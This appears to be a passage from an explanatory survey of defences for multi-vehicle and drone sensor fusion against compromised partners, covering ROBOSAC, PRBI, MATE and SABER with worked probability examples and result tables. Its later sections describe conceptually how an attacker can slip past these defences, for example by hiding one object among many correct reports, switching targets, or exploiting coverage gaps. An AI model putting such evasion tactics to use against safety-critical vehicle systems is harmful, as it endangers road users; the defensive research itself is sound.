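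Sending finished boxes takes little bandwidth. In *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy* by Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), a drone's message with its position, camera settings and one tracked object takes 3,448 bits. Ten such messages a second need about 35 kilobits per second, while ten uncompressed full-HD video frames a second need nearly 500 megabits per second. Feature maps need more bandwidth than boxes but less than raw video, and they preserve more context than boxes.

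Feature maps are harder to defend than lists of boxes because the network mixes all the maps before it produces the fused detections. One false map can therefore change the whole list of detections, whereas a false list of boxes is only one input to a vote. The fusion step can still decode each map separately to find the boxes that map would produce, but this takes extra computation.

### Consensus by sampling

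ROBOSAC, from *Among Us* by Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), protects vehicles that fuse feature maps. It looks for a group of partners whose data agrees with the vehicle's own view:

1. Run the detector on the vehicle's own data alone.
2. Choose s partners at random, fuse their feature maps with the vehicle's own, and run the detector again.
3. Match the two lists of boxes and measure how well they agree.
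4. If they agree closely enough, use the fused list. Otherwise, return to step 2 and choose another group.
5. After N failed attempts, use the list from the vehicle's own data.

If a share η of the partners is fooled, a random group of s partners contains no fooled one with probability (1 − η)^s. To find such a group with probability p, the vehicle needs at most this many samples, rounded up:

N = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (1 − η)^s)

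Suppose 20 per cent of partners are fooled, and the vehicle needs a 99 per cent chance of drawing at least one sample of three partners with none fooled. The chance that any one sample meets this condition is 0.8³ = 0.512, so the number of samples required is ln(0.01) / ln(1 − 0.512) = 6.4, which rounds up to seven.

The formula treats each choice as independent, as if the vehicle had an unlimited supply of partners. In the tests it had five. With one of them fooled, only 4 of the 10 possible groups of three are safe, so the true chance per sample is 0.4 and seven samples succeed 97 per cent of the time. The difference is larger when the vehicle wants to use every honest partner:

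| Fooled partners out of 5 | Partners wanted | Samples from the formula | Expected success with 5 partners | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 97% | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 87% | 89% |
| 2 | 3 | 19 | 86% | 86% |
| 3 | 2 | 27 | 94% | 97% |

In the second row, 99 per cent certainty would take 21 samples instead of nine.

Li and colleagues tested ROBOSAC on simulated lidar data from six vehicles at a junction. The table gives average precision, the single-class version of mAP, at an IoU of 0.5. In the rows with a fooled partner, ROBOSAC searched for three partners that had not been fooled.

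| Data used | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Five honest partners | 81.3 |
| Three honest partners | 78.0 |
| One fooled partner, ROBOSAC with up to 7 samples | 77.3 |
| One fooled partner, ROBOSAC with 1 sample | 69.8 |
| Own data only | 63.5 |
| One fooled partner, no defence | 39.7 |

Without a defence, sharing data with one fooled partner was much worse than not sharing. Even one sample per frame was better than not sharing, because the vehicle falls back on its own data when the sample fails.

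ROBOSAC does not require knowing the attack in advance. A detector trained against one attack method scored 75.6 under that method but 43.2 under a different one, while ROBOSAC scored 77.9 under the first and 74.5 under the second. To estimate the share of fooled partners, the vehicle first uses data from all of them, then from smaller groups, until a group's results agree with its own detections.

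Each sample takes about 27 milliseconds, so a vehicle that receives five frames per second has time for about seven samples per frame. If its partners stay the same, the vehicle needs to search only in the first few frames and can then ignore the partners it has identified as fooled.

The method assumes that the vehicle's own detections are correct, so if a patch or false lidar points fool the vehicle, it judges others against wrong detections. The method also detects only attacks that change much of the list. The attacks in these tests caused many errors at once, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that subtler ones might get through.

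### When most vehicles are fooled

PRBI, from *All Vehicles Can Lie* by Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), drops the assumption that the vehicle can trust its own data. It also fuses feature maps, but compares the resulting detections with those from the previous frame. The similarity between consecutive frames is the number of matched boxes divided by the number of distinct boxes across the two frames. It is normally about 0.8, but rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack.

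In each frame, PRBI divides the vehicles into two groups, fuses each group's data and compares both results with the previous frame. Each vehicle in a group that passes gets one point. A fooled vehicle makes its group fail, so it never earns points. The share of groups that pass also indicates how many vehicles are fooled. If each vehicle is assigned to a group by coin toss, the probability that a given group contains none of the k fooled vehicles is 1/2^k, so a pass rate of one in four suggests two fooled vehicles. PRBI puts the most suspicious vehicles in one group so that the other is more likely to pass.

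With five vehicles, PRBI identified every fooled one, even when there were four of them. It wrongly excluded some honest vehicles only when two were fooled, at a rate of 6 per cent. It needed 2.5 comparisons per frame on average, against 7.1 for ROBOSAC. With two fooled vehicles and V2VNet, a common way of fusing feature maps, the average precision at an IoU of 0.5 was:

| Data used | Average precision |
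|---|---|
| All vehicles, no attack | 80.7 |
| PRBI | 69.9 |
| ROBOSAC | 64.1 |
| One vehicle alone | 56.4 |
| All vehicles, no defence | 10.7–17.0 |

The bound n ≥ 2k + 1 applies when the members' reports are the only evidence. PRBI also has a correct list from the previous frame, so it can succeed with four of five vehicles fooled without contradicting the bound. However, PRBI assumes that the first frame is correct. If an attack is already under way when the vehicles meet, an incorrect list could become the reference.

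Larger groups also take much longer to sort out. Yu and colleagues found that groups of five vehicles needed about two to four frames, groups of 15 needed about 100, and groups of 20 needed up to 500. At five frames per second, 500 frames take 100 seconds, and many of the vehicles would have driven apart by then.

### Trust that changes with the evidence

Consensus sampling accepts or rejects whole groups, whereas trust estimation gives each member a score that changes over time and weights that member by its score in the fusion. Hallyburton and Pajic developed this approach for members that share tracked boxes, which are boxes linked from frame to frame.

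Ordinary tracking software keeps a score for the probability that each track is a real object. In *Bayesian Methods for Trust in Collaborative Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2024), Hallyburton and Pajic found that even a few compromised members of a group can manipulate this score. They therefore estimate how much to trust each track and each member together. A track gains trust when trusted members report it, and a member gains trust when it reports trusted tracks.

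The drone version, in which every drone keeps its own estimates, repeats three steps:

1. Carry the previous trust estimates forward to the current time.
2. Predict what each nearby drone should have detected from its position and field of view, compare this with what it reported, and turn the result into a trust measurement with a value and a confidence.
3. Use the measurements to update the trust in drones and tracks.

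The field of view determines what a missing report means:

| Member's report | Effect on trust in the member |
|---|---|
| Reports an object that trusted members also report | Rises |
| Reports no object where trusted members do, with a clear view of the spot | Falls |
| Reports no object there, but the spot is outside its view | Unchanged |
| Reports an object that trusted members with a clear view do not | Falls |

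A quorum vote would count both missing reports as votes against the object. The field of view is easy to calculate for drones that look straight down. On the ground, buildings and vehicles block the view, so *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) traces the lidar beams' paths to estimate which areas each member can see.

Each trust estimate is a Beta distribution defined by two running totals, a for supporting evidence and b for contradicting evidence. Its mean is a / (a + b). In a simplified version where each report counts as one unit, a member with a = 9 and b = 1 has a trust of 0.9. After ten more reports, all contradicted, its trust falls to 9 / 20 = 0.45, while a fixed weight based on validation accuracy would still be 0.9. A drawback is that trust takes time to fall, so an attacker who behaves honestly at first keeps a high weight during the first frames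 of an attack.

Hallyburton and Pajic report that weighting by trust significantly reduced errors in the fused result and accurately identified compromised members. According to Hallyburton's dissertation, the weighting reduced the harm from invented objects, hidden objects and shifted positions in simulated cities, and performance stayed high when there was no attack.

### One false report among many correct ones

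A single trust score per member is weak against an attacker who changes only one object. Suppose a member correctly reports 19 objects and hides a twentieth in each of ten frames. Starting from a = b = 1, its totals are a = 191 and b = 11, and its trust is 0.95. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the member keeps adding 19 correct reports for each time it hides the object.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, address this with SABER, which keeps the general trust score from MATE and adds a separate score for suspicious pairs of a member and an object. In the example, the score for the hidden object alone would be 1 / 12, or 0.08. SABER works as follows:

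1. For each member and nearby object, keep a running total that rises with every suspicious report or omission and falls with every normal one, but never below zero.
2. When the total passes a threshold, open a separate trust score for that pair, and count the recent contradictions towards it.
3. Estimate the probability q that the object is real from the other members' reports only.
4. Compare the member's report with q. The evidence has a weight proportional to |2q − 1|, so it counts for nothing when the others are evenly divided.
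5. Limit the member's overall trust to its lowest pair score.

The comparison used simulated traffic scenes with three to five vehicles, one of them controlled by the attacker. After ten frames without an attack, the attacker hid or invented one object for ten frames. Each cell gives the percentage of attackers that the defence flagged, then the percentage of honest vehicles it flagged. The LUCIA defence lowers the influence of partners whose feature maps differ from the others.

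| Defence | Shared boxes, hidden object | Shared boxes, invented object | Shared features, hidden object | Shared features, invented object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | – | – | 3.9 / 3.5 | 1.9 / 1.9 |
| LUCIA | – | – | 30.0 / 27.7 | 27.1 / 27.4 |
| MATE | 97.2 / 14.5 | 11.4 / 10.1 | 94.7 / 26.0 | 34.3 / 20.7 |
| SABER | 90.3 / 3.5 | 100 / 5.6 | 85.9 / 1.3 | 87.6 / 1.4 |

ROBOSAC flagged attackers barely more often than honest members because it compares whole lists of detections. If an attacker hides one object out of ten, the other nine still match, giving a similarity of 0.9. The comparison did not include PRBI, but its check against the previous frame has the same weakness, since ordinary consecutive frames have a similarity below 0.9.

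MATE detected hidden objects well but invented ones poorly. An invented object has no history to contradict it, and the attacker's reports raise the estimated probability that it is real. SABER avoids the second problem by leaving the member being judged out of the calculation of q. When Liu and colleagues put that member back, detection at the same threshold dropped from 100 per cent to zero for invented objects and from 90.3 to 5.5 per cent for hidden ones.

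These percentages depend on the threshold, and MATE's threshold flagged about 22 per cent of members before any attack began. But SABER also separated attackers from honest members better across all thresholds. For invented objects in shared boxes, a randomly chosen attacker had a lower trust score than a randomly chosen honest member about 96 per cent of the time with SABER and 53 per cent with MATE. Chance would give 50 per cent.

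LUCIA did much better against SOMBRA, flagging 90.9 per cent of attackers and 3.3 per cent of honest members. SOMBRA alters the entire feature map, and LUCIA detects an attack more easily when it disturbs more of the data.

The comparison measures whether the defence flags the attacker by the end of the attack, not whether the final list is correct during the attack. SABER needs several frames to build up evidence. It detected invented objects in shared boxes much more often when the attack lasted ten frames than when it lasted seven. An attack lasting one or two frames may end before SABER reacts, and an attacker can also spread the evidence by switching between objects.

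### Majorities and single observers

Trust estimation has no independent source of truth, so a coordinated majority can lower the trust assigned to honest members. Suppose five members have a car in view, but three have been fooled and do not report it. For simplicity, assume equal trust in all members and, for each member, let q be the share of the other members that report the car.

| Member judged | Others reporting the car | q | Weight of the evidence | Effect |
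|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, reports the car | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Loses trust |
| Fooled, hides the car | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0 | None |

With only two fooled members, the fooled ones lose trust instead. The limit on fooled members is therefore the same as for a vote, unless the system has reason to trust some members more at the start, such as vehicles it has long worked with. Hallyburton and Pajic build such prior trust into their drone system and stress that this trust needs to be accurate. SABER's tests included only one attacker, so they do not show how it performs against a group.

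Vehicles share data mainly to detect objects that only one of them can see, but these defences have the least evidence about those objects. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, a car turning left could not see an oncoming vehicle, and the two vehicles collided when the attacker kept removing the oncoming one from the shared data. If one honest member reports such a vehicle and one fooled member with an equally clear view does not, their reports alone don't show which is right. The honest member's record on other objects may help, but the attacker can build up an equally good record.

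Requiring a second report would discard real vehicles that only one member can see, but accepting a single report would let the attacker report a nonexistent vehicle wherever no honest member can see. The attacker can also withhold a report without losing trust by falsely claiming that the object is outside its view. SABER's threat model excludes such false claims.

An attacker who knows which areas the vehicles can see can more easily find gaps in their coverage. According to *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026), defences such as ROBOSAC inadvertently reveal the group's combined coverage, which an attacker can use to choose when and where to attack. More vehicles with overlapping views would leave fewer gaps, but an operator can't ensure that every road has enough of them.
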